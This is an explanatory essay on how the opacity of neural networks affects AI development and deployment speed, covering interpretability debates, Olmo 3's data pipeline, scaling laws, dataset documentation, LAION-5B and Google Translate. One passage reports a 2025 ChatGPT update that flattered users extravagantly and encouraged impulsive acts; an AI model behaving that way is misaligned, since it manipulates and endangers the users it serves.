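# How the understandability of AI systems affects the speed of their development and deployment

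## What does it mean to understand an AI system, and how can that affect speed?

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers that a computer sets automatically from example data. The people who build such a system know the procedure that sets the numbers in full detail, but they can only partly explain why the finished numbers produce one answer and not another. *Opacity* is the degree to which people cannot tell why a system gives its outputs. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that the makers of the most capable systems admit they cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it.

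Opacity could slow the development and deployment of AI or speed them up. An engineer who does not know why a system fails may spend weeks looking for the cause, and a hospital may turn down a system that nobody can explain to it. But an engineer who can get a system working without understanding it saves the time that understanding would have taken.

### How training differs from programming

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Layers of neurons pass their results to further layers, so that a network can take in a picture as a grid of pixel values and output the name of an animal. People choose the *architecture*, meaning the number of neurons and how they connect, but they don't choose the weights by hand.

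The weights come from *training*, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe for the standard case where every example comes with its right answer. The weights begin as random draws. The computer runs an example through the network and works out the *loss*, a number that measures how far the output lies from the right answer. For every weight it then calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and it moves the weight the other way:

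new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

With a weight of 0.80, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.78. Training repeats this for all the weights over many examples. Language models are first trained in much the same way, with a stretch of text as the example and whatever comes next as the right answer. The builders then test the network on examples they held back from training. If it does well, they usually put it to use; otherwise, they change the settings and train again.

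In a payroll program, someone wrote the line that applies a higher tax rate above a certain income. When a payslip is wrong, someone can find that line, read it and correct it. An image network contains no comparable line for recognizing whiskers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that people who look inside such a system see only vast matrices of numbers.

The change affects the measurements a system works from as well as its final answer. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that in psychiatric brain imaging, a psychiatrist typically helps to pick these measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can defend each choice. When a network builds its own measurements from the raw image, the psychiatrist can't defend them in this way, and it may be hard even to say what they measure. In Quanta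 Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to gardening, since a gardener can water and weed without knowing how a tomato plant works.

### Where opacity comes from

*How the Machine Thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why people call a system a black box. A company or a state may keep its workings secret. The people it affects may lack the technical training to understand it. Or the nature and scale of machine learning may make the system opaque even to an expert with full access.

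US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, says the program's documentation indicates that the calculation is not too complex to follow. The owner could quickly remove most of the opacity by publishing the formula. Publishing a large language model's weights does not make the model understandable. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion weights, and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

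Secrecy about an AI system mostly delays outsiders, such as a court or a buyer, while the developer's own engineers carry on. When a system's scale makes it hard to understand, that delays the engineers too.

Even with full access, an engineer may fail to understand a trained network in two separate ways. Stein and Raidl use *prediction opacity* for not knowing which patterns in the world the network relies on when it gives an output, and *learning opacity* for not understanding how training produced its weights. An engineer could work out exactly which features of a scan drive a diagnosis and still not know why training led the network to use them.

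Learning opacity is odd because it exists even though the developers have the code, the data, the settings and every intermediate value of every weight. Stein and Raidl attribute this opacity to properties that training shares with the weather and animal populations. Small differences at the start can have large effects later, each weight's update depends on all the other weights, and the whole course of training depends on the data. The rule "multiply x by 1 − x, then by 4", a version of one that biologists use for population sizes, shows how small differences can grow. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.53, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996.

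With networks, the recipe for drawing the random starting weights matters most. Stein and Raidl cite two papers on this. In He and colleagues (2015), a network never converged under one recipe but trained normally under another. Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that for one type of neuron, the recipe could change the error rate on held-back examples by as much as 12%. Those experiments are old, and engineers now have recipes that usually work. But they still choose other settings by trial and error, and each wrong guess requires another training run, which is one way a gap in theory adds days to development.

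### Interpretability, explanation, documentation and verification

*Interpretability* means both the study of a model's internal workings in terms people can understand and the degree to which a model allows such study. People often confuse it with related concepts. An *explanation after the fact* uses a separate method to account for a single output, for instance by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that seem to have mattered, but it may not match what the model computed. *Documentation* is a written record of where the data came from, how people changed it, and how they built and tested the system. For the largest datasets, much of that record does not exist.

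Verification means checking whether the system does what it should. It can be done by *behavioural testing*, which means examining the system's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside it, or by *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that the system meets a stated property for every input in a defined set.

A system can have one of these and lack another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, has a written description for every one of its neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a second model to produce these descriptions cheaply, and they scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. The descriptions provide a kind of interpretability but not verification, because no number of them can prove that the model will never give a patient dangerous advice.

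Ratti gives an opposite example, in which a network sorts medical images into cancer and no cancer with high accuracy, but does so by detecting a non-medical mark that happens to be in the images. The network passes its behavioural tests, but because nobody has interpreted it, nobody knows that it relies on the mark. It may then fail at a hospital whose images lack the mark.

Testing an AI system can be valuable even when nobody understands how the system works. The Event Horizon Telescope, the array of radio dishes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, gathers data faster than its collaboration can analyse them. The 2019 image used observations from 2017, and one published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Machine learning could shorten that wait. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may rely on an opaque method here, and need not press for an interpretable one,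 as long as other methods provide an independent check on the results. Opacity may cause almost no delay when such a check exists, but many of the jobs people now give to AI have no other method to check the results against.

### How much do people understand now?

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers who first looked inside neural networks found that concepts seemed to be represented by combinations of neurons, rather than by one neuron each as they had hoped. For example, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", while neurons 1 and 3 together meant "chair". A neuron that seems to represent several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever those concepts don't interfere with each other. If that is right, reading neurons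 one by one is close to hopeless, and researchers must first train a second model to separate the concepts in the original.

Early measurements were consistent with this pessimistic view. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them, and the median score was 0. That same year, an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

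Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and is now a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, has changed his mind. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says that he and much of the field misread the evidence. Cammarata (2026) re-examines the most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The neuron responded to both cat faces and car fronts, and for years it was a standard example of the tangle inside neural networks. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, so it has a single function that people had described badly.

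Cammarata makes the same argument against the original example of superposition, a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in which a car detector appeared to be spread across a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, later neurons should recover it, but Cammarata reports that none do. He knows of no other published circuit that looks like an example of superposition.

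The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, with one for cars in general where a bigger network had many for particular kinds of car. The superposition account predicts instead that single neurons in small networks should respond to unrelated things.

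His evidence for language models is more preliminary. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks much of the apparent jumble comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". That neuron looks arbitrary if you examine it only at the end of training.

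Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises several objections collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are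 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons that a person can sensibly name, while Hilton is estimating how much of the model's computation anyone can explain. Naming neurons gives some information about a model without explaining its computation, much as a list of every employee's job title describes a company without explaining why it closed an office. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

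Hilton's organisation also needs far more understanding than names for neurons provide. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of using the structure of what a model has learned to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, without having seen even one such failure. Nanda may be unenthusiastic for a different reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained that his team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more directly useful problems. Better news about single neurons would therefore not obviously change its plans.

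Potts's objection will be easier to judge when Cammarata and his colleagues publish the technical results they have promised on modern language models. The image-network experiment already seems to offer some evidence for their view, though it concerns a small and old design. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. If most neurons do turn out to have sensible names, the most likely early benefit is a modest one, which is that engineers looking for a fault would have a place to start.

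### A simple model of time

Whether that saves any time overall depends on what else the engineer has to wait for. A rough formula helps to keep the parts separate:

total time = D + n(c + t + d) + A

D is the time it takes to design the system. The team then goes through n rounds, each consisting of a change or training run (c), testing (t) and diagnosis (d). *Diagnosis time* is the time from noticing a fault to knowing its cause. *Development time* covers the design and all the rounds, and ends when the makers consider a version ready. A is the time for approval by the company itself, a regulator or a buyer. In this simple formula, A represents all of *deployment time*, the time from having a ready version to using it in the world.

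The numbers below are invented, purely as an illustration.

| Case | D | n | c | t | d | A | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 30 | 106 |
| Shorter diagnosis | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 90 |
| Shorter diagnosis, approval takes twice as long | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| No diagnosis, more rounds | 20 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 106 |

Cutting diagnosis from six days to two saves four days in each of four rounds, or 16 days in all. If the team does this with a better tool, the project may simply finish 16 days sooner. But suppose the team saves the time by patching symptoms without finding their causes. The buyer's reviewers find no account of what went wrong, ask for more evidence, and take 60 days instead of 30. The extra 30 days of review outweigh the 16 saved on diagnosis, so the project finishes two weeks later than if the engineers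 had looked for the causes.

The last row shows when it is faster to skip diagnosis. A team that just changes something and retrains spends eight days a round, while a team that diagnoses the problem first spends 14. Seven rounds of guessing take as long as the careful team's four, so guessing is faster if it usually works by the fifth or sixth try. The result also depends on how long a training run takes. At c = 5, the guessing team can take three more rounds than the careful team without falling behind. At c = 50, each round takes 53 days with guessing and 59 with diagnosis, so a single extra round puts the guessing team behind.

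The formula doesn't account for teams overlapping their rounds, or for some faults taking far longer to trace than others. It also stops at release, which makes quick testing look better than it is. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT began to flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive acts. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI had tested the update beforehand, and the problem came to light only through users' reports. Goodfire works on tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in telling this story. Still, the release date is a misleading measure of speed in this case, because OpenAI had to start another round after testing and approving the update, with the faulty version already in public use.

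## How are AI systems built from datasets that nobody has read in full?

The first round of training a language model requires trillions of words, and the builders have to decide what to collect, what to throw away and how much of each kind to use. Most companies keep these decisions secret, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes them along with the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made these decisions for a family of models with up to 32 billion weights.

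The main training set for Olmo 3 contains 5.93 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 34,000 years to finish it. The team therefore relied on simple rules, other models and, above all, experiments to build it.

### From web pages to a training set

The Olmo team began with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages for anyone to use. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. A program extracted the readable text from each page's code, and filters then dropped pages from known spam and pornography sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. The filters removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

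Deleting exact duplicates removed 67% of those documents. The team then used a looser comparison to remove near-duplicates, such as the same article under two different headers, which left 9.8 billion documents. Finally, the team cut another 14% of the text by removing repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as menus and footers.

Two small classifiers then sorted every document into one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality levels. The team trained the quality classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from a collection of chatbot conversations and plain-language answers on Reddit. A page therefore scores well if it resembles that collection, and nobody had to define what makes a page good.

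The team also gathered 238 million academic PDFs, some of which contained private information. People helped work out which kinds of document are meant for the public, such as conference papers but not bank statements. But only two language models checked every file. One looked at the first page, and a smaller one looked at the first 5,000 characters.

The final proportions differ a good deal from what was available:

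| Source | Available (billions of tokens) | Used (billions of tokens) | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% |
| Papers with mathematical typesetting | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% |

The team trained the model on the average code document about three times. They discarded the worst web pages and repeated the best up to seven times.

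### Choosing by score

The team chose the proportions, including 6.9% code, by experiment rather than from theory. They trained many tiny models with 30 million weights each, each on a different mix, and tested them all on the same tasks. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted scores from proportions, and picked the mix with the best predicted average, with limits on how often any source could repeat. The web text in the chosen mix contained far more science and software than the web does. When the team tested the mix on models with a billion weights, the average score improved, though scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tasks.

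This only works if tiny models rank the mixes in the same order as large ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), who developed the method, tested this in *Olmix* by training small and billion-weight models on the same mixes. When the small models had at least 15 million weights, the correlation between their rankings and the large models' was above 0.89. With 1 million weights, a size an earlier method had recommended, it fell to 0.73. Chen and colleagues also found that designers of earlier methods had often given no reason for their choices, and that each had proposed a different statistical model and reported that it fitted well.

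A model needs much less training when its data sources are mixed well. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on the best mix needed only a third as many steps to match one trained on the sources in their natural proportions. The researchers could measure this difference without knowing why the mix was better.

After the main stage, the Olmo team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. About 57% of it was *synthetic*, meaning that other models had written or rewritten it. For one dataset, the team generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 problems in a collection of competition mathematics. For others, one model turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and another wrote questions about passages from Wikipedia.

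To judge a candidate dataset, the team usually took a partly trained model and trained it further on 5 billion tokens of the new data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with a model that had received 10 billion tokens of web text instead. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources, ran 80 such tests and kept five sources. They also tried to recreate a successful dataset of computer code under a more permissive licence. With 5 billion tokens, the recreation raised a coding score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. With 12.5 billion tokens, it raised the score by 13.5 points, and the team added it to the training mix without needing to find out why their version was weaker.

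Small models shorten the time each change takes (c in the formula for total time). Olmo 3's largest reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished version, on up to 1,024 high-end chips, which would have cost about $2.75 million to rent. Discovering a bad choice of data at the end of such a run would waste weeks. Across the industry, though, experiments together cost more than final training runs, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

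### Scaling laws predict without explaining

Choosing between two mixes only requires a ranking. To plan a large run, a team also wants to know how good the model will be and how to divide the budget between a bigger model and more data. For this they use *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller runs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights:

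L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which for a language model measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens (not the design time in the earlier formula). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b set how quickly those terms shrink as N and D grow.

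The five constants come from fitting the formula to real runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated them as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, doubling the number of weights cuts the size term by about a fifth. A team forecasts a large run by putting the run's N and D into the formula. The table does this for a small model and for two real ones from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla.

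| Model | Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

A model with a loss of 2.53 typically gives the right next token a probability of about 8%, and a model with a loss of 1.97 gives it about 14%. Chinchilla needs about 4,900 times as much computation as the small model, which makes forecasting from small runs attractive.

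The formula also shows that Gopher had too many weights and too little training data for the amount of computation used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted this from their small runs, then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with a similar amount of computation. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Theory explains only part of the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had a mathematical argument for splitting the loss into three terms, and theory about simpler cases suggested exponents of about one half, but they measured 0.34 and 0.28. Nobody had derived those numbers from the structure of the network or the nature of the text, so the only way to check them was to do more training runs.

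As a result, mistakes can last for years. A scaling law from 2020 implied that a team with ten times the budget should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Several companies then built enormous models and trained them on about 300 billion tokens each, which was far too few. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, but one of their three estimates was faulty because the program that fitted the constants had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues worked this out two years later, after noticing that the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, when the right answer was about 20. The error did little damage to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team trained, because the team used the ratio of about 20 given by the other two estimates.

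Small runs can also mislead people who don't tune them enough. Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million weights, trying different values for settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the small runs and the large run grows.

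Forecasts of a model's performance can be very accurate when the model is only slightly larger than those used to make the forecast. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five small models trained with the same recipe. A trend line through the four smallest predicted the average test score of the largest to within 0.3 points, on a score of 56.5. But the largest was only about twice the size of the next one down, and an average doesn't show how particular abilities change.

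A model's abilities and faults are much harder to forecast than its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that scores on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend only 39% of the time. Small changes in experimental setup could change the trend completely. Models with similar losses can also differ in ability. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.03, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Faults are even harder to forecast, because the formula for loss has no term for a tendency to flatter users or for a home address that the model has memorised. A team that can predict its next model's loss quite precisely still has to train the model to find out what is wrong with it.

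### Unread data makes models harder to interpret

The choice of data also affects how well people can understand a finished model. When researchers name a neuron, they collect texts that activate it and look for what those texts have in common, so the name's accuracy depends on which texts they collect. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this problem about Goodfire's recent work, which includes results on language models. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%, but that figure is an average over the particular texts Goodfire used.

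The post proposes repeating such tests on stranger material, including gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and made-up patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. An explanation of a model is most valuable if it predicts what the model will do in untried situations, and explanations may succeed most easily on ordinary text. The post contains no experiments, so it gives a reason to want more evidence about Goodfire's results but doesn't show that they are wrong.

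Secret training data makes that evidence harder to get, since an outsider can't tell which texts are new to the model. With open data, researchers can check. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how the team traced Olmo's social reasoning back to its training data and found that writing with a lot of dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence. The same method could in principle help engineers trace a fault to its source.

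### What documentation adds, and why people skip it

Since nobody can read these datasets in full, good documentation is the best substitute. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard set of questions, as electronic components come with data sheets. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who will maintain it.

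The best evidence that poor data work delays projects later is *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google. They interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses in India, East and West Africa and the United States about *data cascades*, which are problems with data that cause growing difficulties later in a project. They found that 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. About a fifth described cascades caused by poor documentation between organisations. In one case, a medical robotics project lost four months of data collection because of missing records and an unexplained change to how the data was organised. The interviews show that delays often affect people who had no part in the poor data work that caused them. However, the sample was small and people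 were recalling their own projects, so the study can't be used to estimate how much time a typical project loses.

That also helps explain why people skip documentation. As the study's title suggests, building models brings more recognition than looking after data, and the person who writes the record may never need to use it. Companies also have reasons to keep their sources private, because a list of them is useful to competitors and can help anyone who wants to sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its use of books.

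*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, 20 of them about data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Stricter questions and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall. Training data was again among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Publishing a model's weights didn't guarantee openness about data either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, but their overall scores averaged 30.

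Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, companies name large datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, and describe licensed, user and synthetic data in broader terms. They don't have to list individual works. How much work the summary takes is uncertain, but it is probably less for a company that logged its sources as it went along and can largely copy them out. A company that kept no log has to reconstruct decisions made by people who may have left.

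Even very good documentation has gaps. *SwaFlow* (2026), a project that trained a different kind of language model on Olmo 3's data, found that the files marked repeated passages for removal without explaining how to remove them. The project left the passages in, so its data no longer matched Ai2's. The passages appeared in 14.3% of documents but made up only 1.63% of the text, and keeping them made no difference to the project's internal comparisons.

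### LAION-5B: a delay of eight months

The clearest measured delay involves LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion captioned links to images on the web, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Developers used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. In its response on 19 December, LAION (2023) pointed out that it had applied its own filters before release, but those filters had missed these images. LAION took the dataset offline.

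The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, 255 days after that response. LAION (2024) reports working with Stanford and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which supplied lists of known links and digital fingerprints of known images. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* puts the number of removed links at 2,236, including the 1,008 that Stanford had identified. About one link in every 2.6 million was removed. Sampling the dataset by hand would almost certainly have missed these links, and removing them would have made no visible difference to any scaling law.

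LAION-5B had a datasheet, and its makers had warned that it was not a finished product. But before releasing it, LAION did not check it against lists that specialists already held. That check might also have delayed the original release by months, but people did not yet depend on the dataset. By 2023 they had built products with it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway, a company that had worked on Stable Diffusion, later removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

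LAION's openness also made the delay possible. Stanford could search the links because LAION had published them, and other groups could later use the cleaned list to fix their own copies. If a company had secretly trained on the same images, outsiders would have had much more trouble finding them, and the company might not have been delayed at all.

### Who saves the time, and who pays for it

Leaving data undocumented probably saves time for a team building its first model. The team can use small experiments to find out quickly whether a dataset raises scores, and it can ship the model without recording where all the data came from.

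The advantage shrinks once the dataset starts to change, as it does throughout a real project. Chen and colleagues simulated five rounds of additions and revisions, ending with 64 categories of data. By reusing the proportions they had already worked out for the unchanged categories, they kept 95% of the improvement from a full recalculation, with 74% fewer small training runs. Reusing proportions requires a record of what they were and of what has changed since. The same approach let the Olmo team add its PDFs, which were ready much later than the other sources, without starting again.

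More often, somebody outside the company has to do the work. Wan and colleagues took a year to produce Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and they had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

On questions about data, computing power and other inputs, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points on average as the rest. One of them, IBM, scored 95 out of 100 overall, the highest score in the index's history. A business customer may have to answer to its own customers or regulators for a model's faults, and it can refuse to buy without seeing the records. If that explains the gap, developers find time for documentation when they would lose sales without it.

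## Does building without understanding make engineering faster?

The Olmo team chose its training data by comparing scores, usually without finding out why one mix beat another. Many engineers think this is the right way to build AI. They argue that writing down what people know about a task is slow, and that general methods that learn from data outperform systems built on this knowledge once they have enough computation. They conclude that a team wastes time if it waits to understand a task before building.

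### The case for building first

The statistician Leo Breiman reached a similar view after 13 years as a consultant. His paper *Statistical Modeling* (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% assumed a formula for how nature produces the data and then fitted its constants. The other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for any procedure that made accurate predictions on held-back data.

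One of Breiman's projects shows how slow it can be to rely on expert knowledge. In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency had thousands of compounds a year to check for possible toxicity. A machine could cheaply break up a compound and record the weights of the fragments, but a trained chemist then had to work out the structure from these, and the agency could not find or afford enough chemists. Breiman had records for 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and tested it on the other 5,000. The tree was 95% accurate at detecting whether a compound contained chlorine.

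Building the tree still required some chemistry. Breiman first researched the marks that chlorine leaves in such records and used them to design the 1,500 questions available to the tree. The agency saved time because it no longer needed a chemist for each compound, but it still needed someone who knew what those marks were.

Breiman also thought that much of the understanding in the larger culture was an illusion. Two statisticians can fit different formulas to the same data and reach different conclusions about what causes what, even though both formulas pass all the usual tests. In a simulation with seven variables, Breiman found that standard tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the true relationship was extremely curved. A team that insists on a model it can understand may therefore wait longer and still get a wrong explanation.

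Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI at the carmaker Tesla, applied the argument to programming in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He wrote that for many real problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is much easier than writing a program that produces it. Later changes are easier too. An engineer who needs a faster network can remove half its channels and retrain it, accepting slightly worse results, whereas speeding up a large hand-written program may mean redesigning it. Karpathy acknowledged that engineers will often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. He expected the method to spread wherever people can evaluate results repeatedly and cheaply.

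The claim that general methods eventually win comes mainly from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of systems that learn by trial and error. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, built-in human knowledge helped at first and then stopped helping, and methods that could use more computation eventually did better.

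Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. Methods that improve with computation get most of that benefit automatically, while hand-written rules improve only when someone writes more.

This is good evidence against filling a program with human knowledge of chess or grammar, but much weaker evidence against studying how networks learn. Someone who works out why large networks become unstable during training may make a general method work better without telling the network how to play chess. Sutton's examples also come from fields where success is easy to measure (a program either wins the game or doesn't), which is the same condition Karpathy set.

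### Google Translate in 2016

Google Translate is a useful test because Google replaced a hand-engineered system with a neural one in a product that more than 500 million people used each month. The old system split a sentence into fragments, looked up each fragment in a large statistical table, and applied rules to fix word endings and word order. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes this system as code that hundreds of engineers wrote over ten years.

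In February 2016, researchers at Google proposed replacing Google Translate's existing system with a neural network. Macduff Hughes, who ran Translate, thought this might take three years. A month later, in a test on English and French, the neural system beat the old one by seven points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches several human ones. Hughes said the old system had gained less than half that much in the previous four years. Engineers considered a gain of even one point very good. Hughes suspended all work on the old system, and by November the new one was handling much of the traffic between English and eight other languages.

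Google's technical paper reports a large improvement too, though its best-known number is easy to misread. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, say that the new system reduced translation errors by about 60%. They asked bilingual people to rate translations from 0 to 6:

| Languages | Old system | Neural system | Human translators | Reported improvement |
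|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The percentages measure how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed. From English to Chinese, for example, the gap was 0.95 points and the neural system gained 0.56. The 60% figure therefore doesn't mean that raters counted 60% fewer errors. The raters saw only isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, 500 for each pair of languages, and Wu and colleagues left longer and harder texts for later work.

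The famous nine months need a similar qualification, because they count only the time after the decision to replace the old system. The research papers that made the project possible appeared in September 2014, and Mike Schuster, a Google researcher, had been trying to turn them into a product since then. The whole effort took about 26 months, still less than the three years Hughes had expected it to take from February 2016.

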